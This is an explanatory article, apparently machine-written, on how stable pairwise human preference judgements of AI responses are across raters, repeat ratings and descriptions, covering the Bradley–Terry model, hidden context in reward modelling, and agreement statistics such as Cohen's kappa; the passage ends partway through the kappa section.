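# Stability of pairwise human preference judgements of AI responses across raters and descriptions

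## What raters do when they compare two AI responses

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's choice between two AI responses to the same prompt. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these choices and train their models on them, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, make these choices, typically for pay.

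A judgement is stable to the extent that the choice stays the same when someone else makes it, when the same person makes it again later, or when the rater learns something new about the responses or the person who asked. Stability matters because training uses each choice as evidence about which response is better, and a choice that the rater would have reversed a few days later is weaker evidence.

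### One judgement from start to finish

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of an underspecified prompt, one that omits information needed to tell which response is better. Here are two invented responses from a chat assistant. Response A reads, "Yes. Coffee contains antioxidants, the caffeine keeps you alert, and most adults can enjoy several cups a day." Response B reads, "For most people, in moderation. Caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours, so anyone with hypertension should ask a doctor how much is safe."

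A rater now sees the prompt with A and B side by side. How much the rater knows about the question depends on who wrote it. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters wrote their own messages to the model. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A rater who typed the coffee question into that interface would at least know why they had asked it.

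*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI instead took most of the prompts for its InstructGPT models from its customers and had a team of about 40 contractors judge the responses. OpenAI asked the contractors to do their best to infer what the customer had wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. A contractor looking at the coffee question can't consult the customer, so the contractor assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the customer is a healthy adult who is mildly curious and takes no medication. These filled-in facts are the assumed context.

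Raters also need a criterion. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Instructions can narrow or widen this range of interpretations. For the Community Alignment dataset, researchers told 3,603 raters in five countries to rely solely on their own opinion (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), whereas many projects would have given them a rubric.

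Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer the response they pick. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint, so raters must favour one response. Almost everyone discards most of this detail before training and keeps only the prompt, a response marked "chosen" and a response marked "rejected". Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons on which raters had expressed the weakest available preference, and gave all the others equal weight.

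Developers then fit a reward model to many such records. A reward model is a neural network, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. The rater's choice of A slightly raises the score of every response that resembles A. OpenAI's reward-model data covered about 33,000 training prompts. To save time, its contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

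### The Bradley–Terry model

The step from choices to scores rests on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt *x* and responses *A* and *B*, it gives the probability that a rater chooses *A*:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. When the scores are equal, raters choose each response half the time. Raters choose A about 73% of the time when its score is 1 higher than B's, 88% when it is 2 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats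 the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing a quantity called the loss. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). If the chosen response already scores 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05 and little changes. If it scores 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05 and training pushes strongly to reverse their order. Developers still use this objective. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies it to human preference data from several origins.

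The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to the coffee prompt would not change any prediction. This means we can't tell from the raters' choices whether A and B are both excellent or both poor, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a formal result.

A fitted model can also accurately predict how often raters choose a response without showing why they choose it. Bai and colleagues checked their models' score gaps against held-out choices and found that the models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the frequencies very well. The predictions would be just as accurate whether the raters in the minority were careless, had different tastes or had imagined a different person asking.

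### Why developers collect comparisons instead of scores

Raters could instead score each response on its own, for example out of ten. However, a rater may find it easy to say that response B is safer than response A even when they can't tell whether A deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. According to research cited in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), this is partly because raters making comparisons do not have to hold a scale in memory, where it can shift over time.

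Raters also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by rating and by pairwise comparison. Experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 for the harshest to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of their ratings at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert's ranking was closer to the group's under comparison, with rank correlations (1 means identical orderings) of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 under rating. The gain is modest, and experts still had personal habits when comparing, as some never declared a tie and one did so on about a quarter of pairs.

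The case for comparisons is weaker for the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes the benefits of pairing in general as inconsistent. Comparisons also discard the rater's reasons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) observes that a rater may weigh correctness, clarity, politeness and safety, but the reward model receives only the final choice.

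### Another rater, another day, another description

Keep the prompt and the two coffee responses fixed, word for word, and change one thing at a time.

One rater may choose response A, while another finds A glib, likes the warning in response B, and chooses B. Agreement between raters is how often different raters make the same choice on the same pair. If 70% of a large pool choose A and the rest choose B, two raters drawn at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Raters who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often report statistics such as kappa that correct for chance.

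The first rater might see the same pair again later in the week, with no reminder of the earlier answer, and this time pick B because it seems more careful. Test–retest agreement is how often one rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, showed participants the same pairs again after three days and counted whether each participant still preferred the same response, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

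Finally, suppose the rater and the day stay the same, but the rater learns a new fact. Malaviya and colleagues imagine the assistant following up the coffee question with "Do you have hypertension?" and the user replying "Yes." A rater who reads this has good reason to switch from A to B. The responses have not changed, but the rater now has a new description of them, as answers for a person with high blood pressure. A description is whatever a rater takes a response to be, including who it is for, who or what wrote it, and the criterion that applies. Description invariance is the condition that a preference does not change when the same items are described differently.

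Breaking this condition can be a mistake or good judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". The two phrases carry the same information, so the change is unjustified. The coffee rater, by contrast, learned something relevant, and ignoring it would have been poor judgement.

A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may repeat every choice when retested and still disagree with a colleague who reads it as "supportive". High test–retest agreement therefore does not guarantee that raters are judging the same thing.

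### Why the data seldom show it

Measuring the stability of a preference judgement requires at least two judgements of the same pair, but usually only one is collected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons". The public dataset MultiPref has four judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of the four, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

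A single rater's choice does not show how many other raters would agree. If 70% of possible raters would choose A, one rater will probably choose A, and the record will be the same as it would be if every rater preferred A.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are exceptions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five raters judged each pair in HelpSteer2. Jha (2026) wanted to compare pools of raters in *Whose Gold?* but could not use HelpSteer2 because the release had only aggregated scores and no rater identities. Jha also excluded PRISM, a large collection of conversations, because it assigns one participant to each conversation. Repeat ratings of the same output by the same person are even rarer, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom include them.

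### Disagreement as noise

With so little repetition in the data, developers have to assume something about the judgements they did not collect. They usually assume that for each prompt there is one fixed probability that a response is preferred to another, that each label is a noisy sample of that probability, and that with enough labels the noise averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe this assumption and then question it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Jha writes that the field treats raters as "noisy instruments measuring a single underlying quantity". Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring clip never exceeds 95%, however large the score gap.

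Some disagreement fits this picture well. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for unwanted variation, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, that obscures a true label. It uses "signal" for disagreement that arises because the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Choices between two responses cannot be sorted into these bins by looking at the label. Imagine three pools of raters, each of which chooses coffee response A 70% of the time:

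| Why the pool splits | Agreement between raters | Test–retest agreement | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rater wavers, and picks A seven times in ten | 58% | 58% | More labels, which reveal a mild shared lean towards A |
| Seven in ten raters always like A better, and three always like B | 58% | 100% | No number of labels; the raters want different things |
| All would choose A for a healthy asker and B for one with high blood pressure, and three in ten always picture the second | 58% | 100% | Telling raters who is asking |

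The Bradley–Terry model fits all three pools with the same score gap, about 0.85, because the formula gives 70% at that gap. This gap summarises the first pool fairly but the third badly. Raters in the third pool agree completely about which response suits which person, yet the reward model ranks A above B for everyone who types the question, including people for whom every rater would have chosen B. More labels of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in that ranking.

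Ghafouri and colleagues criticize the standard assumption but accept that it is plausibly adequate for many tasks, especially where one response is clearly better. How far it holds elsewhere depends on which of these pools real raters resemble. Some of the evidence comes from datasets in which several raters judged the same pair or one rater judged it twice, and some from experiments in which researchers changed what raters knew about the asker, the author or the criterion. In a smaller set of studies, researchers train reward models on unstable labels and measure the resulting harm.

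## Theory of when raters should agree

If disagreement between raters is noise, as is usually assumed, how often they agree depends only on how clearly one response is better.

### If all disagreement were noise

Suppose every rater picks the better response with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both pick the better response, which has probability *p*², or when both pick the worse one, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Therefore

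$$\text{agreement between raters} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns a score gap into a value of *p*, so it also predicts an agreement rate for each gap:

| Score gap | Chance that a rater picks the better response | Agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.23 | 77% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) cites earlier work reporting that agreement between human raters on binary comparisons can be as low as about 65%. Solving the formula for *p* at 65% agreement gives (1 + √0.3)/2, or about 0.77. So if noise were the only source of disagreement, raters who agree 65% of the time would each pick the better response about 77% of the time.

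That calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but a dataset's agreement rate is an average over pairs. Raters who are unanimous on 30% of pairs and choose at random on the other 70% also agree 65% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50). The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to agreement on any particular pair.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression on an observer each time, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. He defined the scale of excellence so that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution. In his simplest case, the impressions of all specimens vary equally and independently, so the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression.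 If observers prefer one specimen 77% of the time, the average difference is about 0.75 of its standard deviations above zero. The distance between the two specimens is therefore 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06, times the standard deviation of a single impression.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, and report that the two curves usually fit data almost equally well. They also collect arguments for the logistic curve. One starts by requiring that odds multiply, so that if raters favour A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they should favour A over C at 6 to 1.

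Thurstone built his theory for one observer who judges the same pair many times. To apply it to many observers who each judge the pair once, he had to assume that their impressions also follow a normal distribution. He thought this was safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. AI preference datasets consist almost entirely of this second kind of judgement.

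### The same split with no noise

Suppose instead that raters disagree with each other but each always makes the same choice, as in the coffee example, where each rater pictures the same asker every time. If 77% choose response A and 23% choose B, two raters drawn at random agree 0.77² + 0.23² of the time, which is again 65%.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) models each rater as having a personal probability of choosing a given response. The share of choices the response receives is the average of these probabilities. In the special case where every probability is 0 or 1, this share is the fraction of raters who prefer the response. An average of 0.77 could mean that every rater has a probability of 0.77, or that 77% of raters have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0.

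*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what a single round of labels can determine about rater disagreement. It codes a choice as +1 for one response and −1 for the other, so each rater has an average choice *m* over many imagined repetitions. The mean of *m* across raters, μ, measures which response the population leans towards, and the variance, τ, measures lasting disagreement. Anonymous labels from a single round determine only μ. At a split of 77 to 23, μ is about 0.55, but τ can be anywhere from 0, where all disagreement is noise, to 1 − μ², or about 0.70, where all of it is permanent.

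When an interface forces a choice, the labels don't show whether some raters saw no difference and picked at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that an even split could come from raters who waver, from two opposed camps, or from raters who all consider the responses tied. Any test that uses only these labels to distinguish two of these explanations, however many labels there are, will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of the two.

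A second judgement from the same rater does help, and a short calculation shows why. Let rater *i* choose A with probability *pᵢ*. If the rater answers twice, independently, the answers match with probability 1 − 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Averaging over raters and subtracting the agreement between different raters leaves

$$\text{test–retest agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

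If disagreement is pure noise, every *pᵢ* is 0.77, the variance is zero, and test–retest agreement is 65%, the same as agreement between raters. If each rater's assumption is fixed, the variance is about 0.175, so test–retest agreement is higher by twice that, or 35 percentage points, and reaches 100%. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same identity in their notation, where the difference is τ/2. Since a variance cannot be negative, raters should on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other.

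*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reproduces an example of this from Bradley and Terry (1952). Two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. Judge 1 preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and Judge 2 preferred it in 7 of 10. In the pooled results the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is consistent with no preference. A test for disagreement between the judges gave a chi-square statistic of about 8.5 on 2 degrees of freedom. A value at least that large would arise about 1.4% of the time if both judges had the same underlying preferences. The percentage is approximate because there were so few tastings, but the test would have been impossible if the judges had not repeated their comparisons.

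The calculation from repeated judgements assumes that the rater answers afresh each time, so a rater who remembers and repeats an earlier answer will look more settled than they are. It also doesn't separate noise from changes in the context that the rater imagines. Someone who pictures a healthy asker on Monday and a patient on Thursday will switch from A to B for a good reason, but a population of such raters produces the same 65% on retest as one that wavers at random.

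Telling raters who is asking distinguishes these cases. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for a 77 to 23 split between raters. The last column assumes that this information settles which response suits the asker but doesn't change how much raters waver or differ in taste.

| Why raters split | Agreement between raters | Test–retest agreement | Agreement between raters told who is asking |
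| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rater wavers | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Each rater always assumes the same asker | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Each rater imagines an asker anew each time | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Raters have different, settled tastes | 65% | 100% | 65% |

Each test alone leaves two pairs of rows looking alike, so both are needed. Real pools of raters presumably mix all four, so the observed rates would fall in between.

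Doing this for every pair of responses would take a very large number of judgements. Saravanan and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed to guarantee a correct diagnosis with a given probability. For one pair 0.1 from the threshold between "noise" and "lasting disagreement", it requires about 15,000 repeated judgements, and four times as many single ones, to be 95% sure. This is a worst-case guarantee. Their simulations used at most 64 repeats alongside 512 single labels, though on synthetic data that matched their assumptions. Still, the formula suggests that researchers will usually have to estimate these quantities over whole datasets.

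### Guessing the asker and judging the answer

So far "context" has meant whatever a rater happens to imagine. Pitis and colleagues turn it into a model, which they call the intent–utility formalism. A user has an intent *i*, which covers what the user wants and why. The user writes a prompt *x* that expresses the intent only partly. The rater reads the prompt, infers an intent, and then chooses between the responses according to the Bradley–Terry model for that intent:

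$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i,y_1) - u(i,y_2)\big)$$

*u*(*i*, *y*) is the utility of response *y* to someone with intent *i*. Unlike in the standard model, utility depends on the intent rather than the prompt. Two raters who agree on what suits every possible asker can still prefer different responses, because they infer different intents from the same prompt.

Pitis and colleagues connect this to a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is basic if the person means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons require non-basic judgements. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and to a question about etiquette, on where the user lives. Even a preference for correct arithmetic is not quite basic, since a teacher writing a multiple-choice test needs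 plausible wrong answers. A teacher would normally say so in the prompt, but problems arise when users leave out something that matters.

The model allows a precise statement of how much such omissions can cost. Divide the possible intents into contexts *z*, such as "novice" and "expert". Let *p_z* be the probability of context *z* given the prompt, and let Δ_z be the true score gap between the two responses in that context. Pitis and colleagues define the overall gap as the average across contexts, which is called expected utility. A reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, written with hats. Its error is

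$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z - \sum_z \hat p_z \hat\Delta_z$$

Next, subtract and add back a mixed quantity that combines the true probabilities with the estimated gaps, $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$. This leaves the error unchanged but allows a regrouping:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z (p_z - \hat p_z)$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

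$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|$$

The first sum is the context-specific error, from misjudging which response suits a given asker. The second is the context-inference error, from misjudging who is likely to be asking. The error in each context's probability is weighted by the size of the estimated gap between the responses in that context, so a wrong guess about the asker adds nothing to the sum if both responses are estimated to suit that asker equally well.

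Suppose a prompt has two responses, one in plain language and one technical. 60% of askers are novices, for whom the plain response scores 2 points higher, and 40% are experts, for whom the technical response scores 4 points higher. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, slightly in favour of the technical response. A model with the correct gap for each group but an estimate of 80% novices gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.8, which favours the plain response. Its error is 1.2. The bound is also 1.2, because the first sum is zero and the second is 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2.

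The inequality also holds if the quantities with hats belong to a second rater instead of a reward model. It then limits how far apart the two raters' overall gaps can be, and splits that distance into differences about what suits each asker and differences about who is asking.

Errors can cancel, so a large bound doesn't imply a large error. The split between context-inference error and context-specific error depends on how finely we divide the contexts. With no contexts, every mistake counts as context-specific error. At the other extreme, a "context" could state which response is preferred, making the judgement trivial and leaving all the difficulty in inferring the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off in between, and suggest that it may be better to spend money on having people specify the context than on having them rank responses to ambiguous prompts. That only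 works if the judgement becomes easy once the context is known. They set out to test this with a dataset in which changing the context reverses the preference.

### What pooled choices teach a reward model

Standard training pools all the choices and fits one score per response, without estimating who is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the asker they imagined or the criterion they applied. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer a response to the other candidates.

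The proof is short. For each pair, the slope of the training loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted probability minus the observed one. At the best fit the slopes for each response must sum to zero, so the model's average predicted win rate for a response equals its observed average win rate. For *n* candidate responses, with each response counted as tying with itself,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

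The left side is the Borda count of response *a*. The right side is the same increasing function of *r*(*a*) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.

With only two responses, the Borda winner is the one chosen more than half the time. In the plain-versus-technical example, suppose 60% of raters assume a novice and 40% an expert. Those who assume a novice choose the plain response 88% of the time, and those who assume an expert choose it 1.8% of the time. The pooled share is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.018, or about 54%. The reward model therefore favours the plain response, with a learned gap of about +0.14, even though the average gap across raters is −0.4, which favours the technical one.

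Raters in this example agree with each other only 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. But those who picture a novice agree 79% of the time, and those who picture an expert agree 96% of the time. If each rater always pictures the same asker, test–retest agreement is 86%. An analyst with one label per rater would probably conclude that the two responses are about equally good, even though hardly any expert would accept the plain one.

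(Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that a rater with a given context in mind never wavers, in which case the pooled share would be exactly 60%. The 54% comes from letting raters waver within each context, as Pitis and colleagues do.)

Whether the Borda result is a mistake depends on whether the average gap is the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Most comparisons favor answers without this information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the wealthier students, but the poorer ones lose information that could determine whether they can afford college. The average is clearly the better guide in this case. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to whoever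 has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and Borda gives such preferences less weight.

Averaging also needs a common unit. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. Raters who picture an expert choose the technical response 98% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 4. They may do so because the wrong answer would seriously harm an expert, or because the difference is easy to see but hardly matters. The claim that the experts' gap should outweigh the novices' assumes the first explanation, and we can't tell from the choices which one is right.

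Even if everyone accepted the average as the target, it could not in general be inferred from pooled choices. A population in which every rater has a gap of +0.14 would also choose the plain response 54% of the time, but its average gap would be positive instead of negative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when raters never waver within a context, no learning method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to raters who do waver. It also shows that two labels from the same person make it possible to estimate how much the gap varies across people and to correct approximately for that variation.

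Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context shifts the utility of every response by independent, identically distributed random amounts. This assumption is close to the noise theory. It fails where context systematically favours one kind of response, as expertise does with technical answers.

With more than two responses, pooling causes another problem. Mixing two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model generally produces choices that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses:

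| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The pooled odds are 0.99 for response 1 over response 2, and 1.08 for response 2 over response 3. If odds multiplied, response 1 would beat response 3 at odds of about 1.08, but the actual odds are 1.35.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training on such data finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. Developers set these weights when they decide which responses to show raters. In the example above, responses 1 and 2 appear equally often and response 3 rarely. Raising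 response 3's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves response 1 ahead of response 2, although no rater's preferences have changed. The effect remains even with infinitely many labels.

Shirali and colleagues checked whether this could happen with real opinions by estimating preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top-ranked option for 136. These percentages may not carry over to comparisons of AI responses, because the survey questions had only a few fixed answers.

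Pooling benefits responses that few people dislike. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 paper, describes the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but the Borda winner is the medium summary, which nobody strongly wants.

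### When a new description should change the choice

Rational choice theory has traditionally required description invariance. If *c*(*S*, *f*) is the response that a rater chooses from a set *S* under description *f*, invariance requires *c*(*S*, *f*) = *c*(*S*, *f*′) for any two descriptions *f* and *f*′ of the same items.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people violate invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. They asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. In 1986 they argued that people mostly respect invariance when they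 can easily see that two descriptions are equivalent, but often violate it otherwise. A rater who compares two AI responses normally sees one description, so nothing alerts them that another wording might have changed their choice.

The economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein made descriptions part of the theory in 2008. In their model, a person chooses from a set of options together with a frame, an observable feature such as the order of the options that should not matter to a rational assessment but affects the choice anyway. If a rater picks response A under one frame and B under another, an observer who sees only the choices may conclude that the rater is indifferent. Preference datasets put developers in this position because they record the choice but rarely what the rater had in mind.

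Salant and Rubinstein define frames as irrelevant, but much of what raters assume about a response is relevant, as the asker's blood pressure is to the coffee question. Pitis and colleagues' model can be used to separate relevant descriptions from irrelevant ones. A rater has good reason to switch preferences if a new description changes what they should believe about the asker's intent or how well a response serves it. If it changes neither, switching is a mistake.

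Some cases are still hard to place. Suppose the rater learns that a doctor wrote response B. If the rater can't check the claim about caffeine and blood pressure, the author's profession is evidence that the claim is true, and it is reasonable to give B more credit. If response B were a limerick about coffee, the rater could judge it by reading it, and the author would matter much less. Wording alone can also carry information. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. In an experiment, the researcher usually picks the wording at random, so it carries no hint, but participants don't know that.

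When a rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind and picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. They object when the choice varies with something the reward model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation, or when the rater has no preference at all. All of these cases can produce the same 75%, so to tell them apart researchers have to change the description deliberately and see which changes make raters switch.

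### One criterion, several readings

Raters can also differ in how they understand the question. In psychological testing, a construct is the thing a test is meant to measure, and an indicator is a question used to measure it. An indicator has measurement invariance if it measures the construct in the same way for everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "which response is more helpful?" often lacks this property, and that averaging the answers then combines measurements of different things.

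Suppose raters divide equally among the three readings of "helpful" mentioned earlier (informative, supportive and actionable), and only the supportive reading favours coffee response A. Two random raters would then agree 56% of the time, and every rater would repeat their choice on a retest. Telling them who the asker is might not change their choices, because they may all already picture the same person. In the table of four explanations, these raters would show the same pattern as raters with different tastes.

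The formal results don't separate these causes of disagreement either. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ, their measure of lasting disagreement, may reflect different values, but also different rubrics or interpretations of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other tools: interviews in which raters explain how they understood the criterion, and differential item functioning, a statistical test of whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike respond differently to a particular question. If raters want different things, it may make sense to train models that adapt to each user. If they have read an instruction differently, developers should rewrite the instruction.

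Researchers can test whether raters are applying different criteria by defining "helpful" precisely and seeing whether agreement rises. A rise would show that they were, but the raters may still disagree about more than the word's meaning. For example, someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they believe that people who ask for help usually need support. Raters who follow the new definition would then agree about which response fits it, but still disagree about which one the assistant should give.

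## Statistics for agreement between raters and its stability

Researchers need a measure of agreement to test whether a more precise definition of "helpful" makes raters agree more. There are many such measures, and the same set of judgements can score 83% on one, 67% on another and 0.33 on a third.

### Counting matches

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, which is how often two raters choose the same response. Three raters judging the same two responses form three pairs. If all three choose A, every pair agrees and agreement is 100%. If two choose A and one chooses B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement is 33%. A dataset's pairwise agreement is the average over its comparisons.

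Many papers instead report the share of raters who match the majority, as Malaviya and colleagues do. A unanimous trio still scores 100%, but a two-to-one split scores 67% instead of 33%. With only two options, at least two of three raters always agree, so the score cannot fall below 67%.

Three raters who toss coins are unanimous a quarter of the time, so on average they score

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$$

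If the interface also allows ties, and raters pick at random among three equally likely answers, they are unanimous 1/9 of the time, split two to one 2/3 of the time, and give three different answers 2/9 of the time. In that last case any one answer serves as the "majority", and it matches one rater in three:

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 63\%$$

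Without any added context, agreement among Malaviya and colleagues' human raters was between 66% and 71%, depending on which two models had written the responses. The paper describes these rates as excluding ties. However, they are all multiples of 1/300 (to rounding), which is what 100 comparisons with three judgements each would give if ties counted. If ties did count, the right chance level depends on how often raters declared them. Raters who called a tie 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random would score about 69%. So agreement may have been hardly better than chance, even though the rates are well above 50%.

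With exactly three raters and two options, pairwise agreement is twice the majority score minus one, so a majority score of 83% means pairwise agreement of about 66%.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance in 1960. Let *P*ₒ be the observed agreement between two raters and *P*ₑ the agreement they would reach if each kept their own overall frequencies but answered at random. Then

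$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative below it. Here are two invented sets of 100 comparisons, in which the raters' splits go each way equally often:

| Both choose A | Both choose B | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 50.5% | 0.39 |
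| 68 | 2 | 30 | 70% | 71.8% | −0.06 |

In the top row each rater chooses A 55% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. In the bottom row each chooses A 83% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 72%. Raters could choose A this often if it were always the response of a stronger model. Both usually prefer A, but they don't agree on the exceptions. Each prefers B 17 times, and they both prefer B in the same comparison only twice, when chance alone would produce about three such cases.

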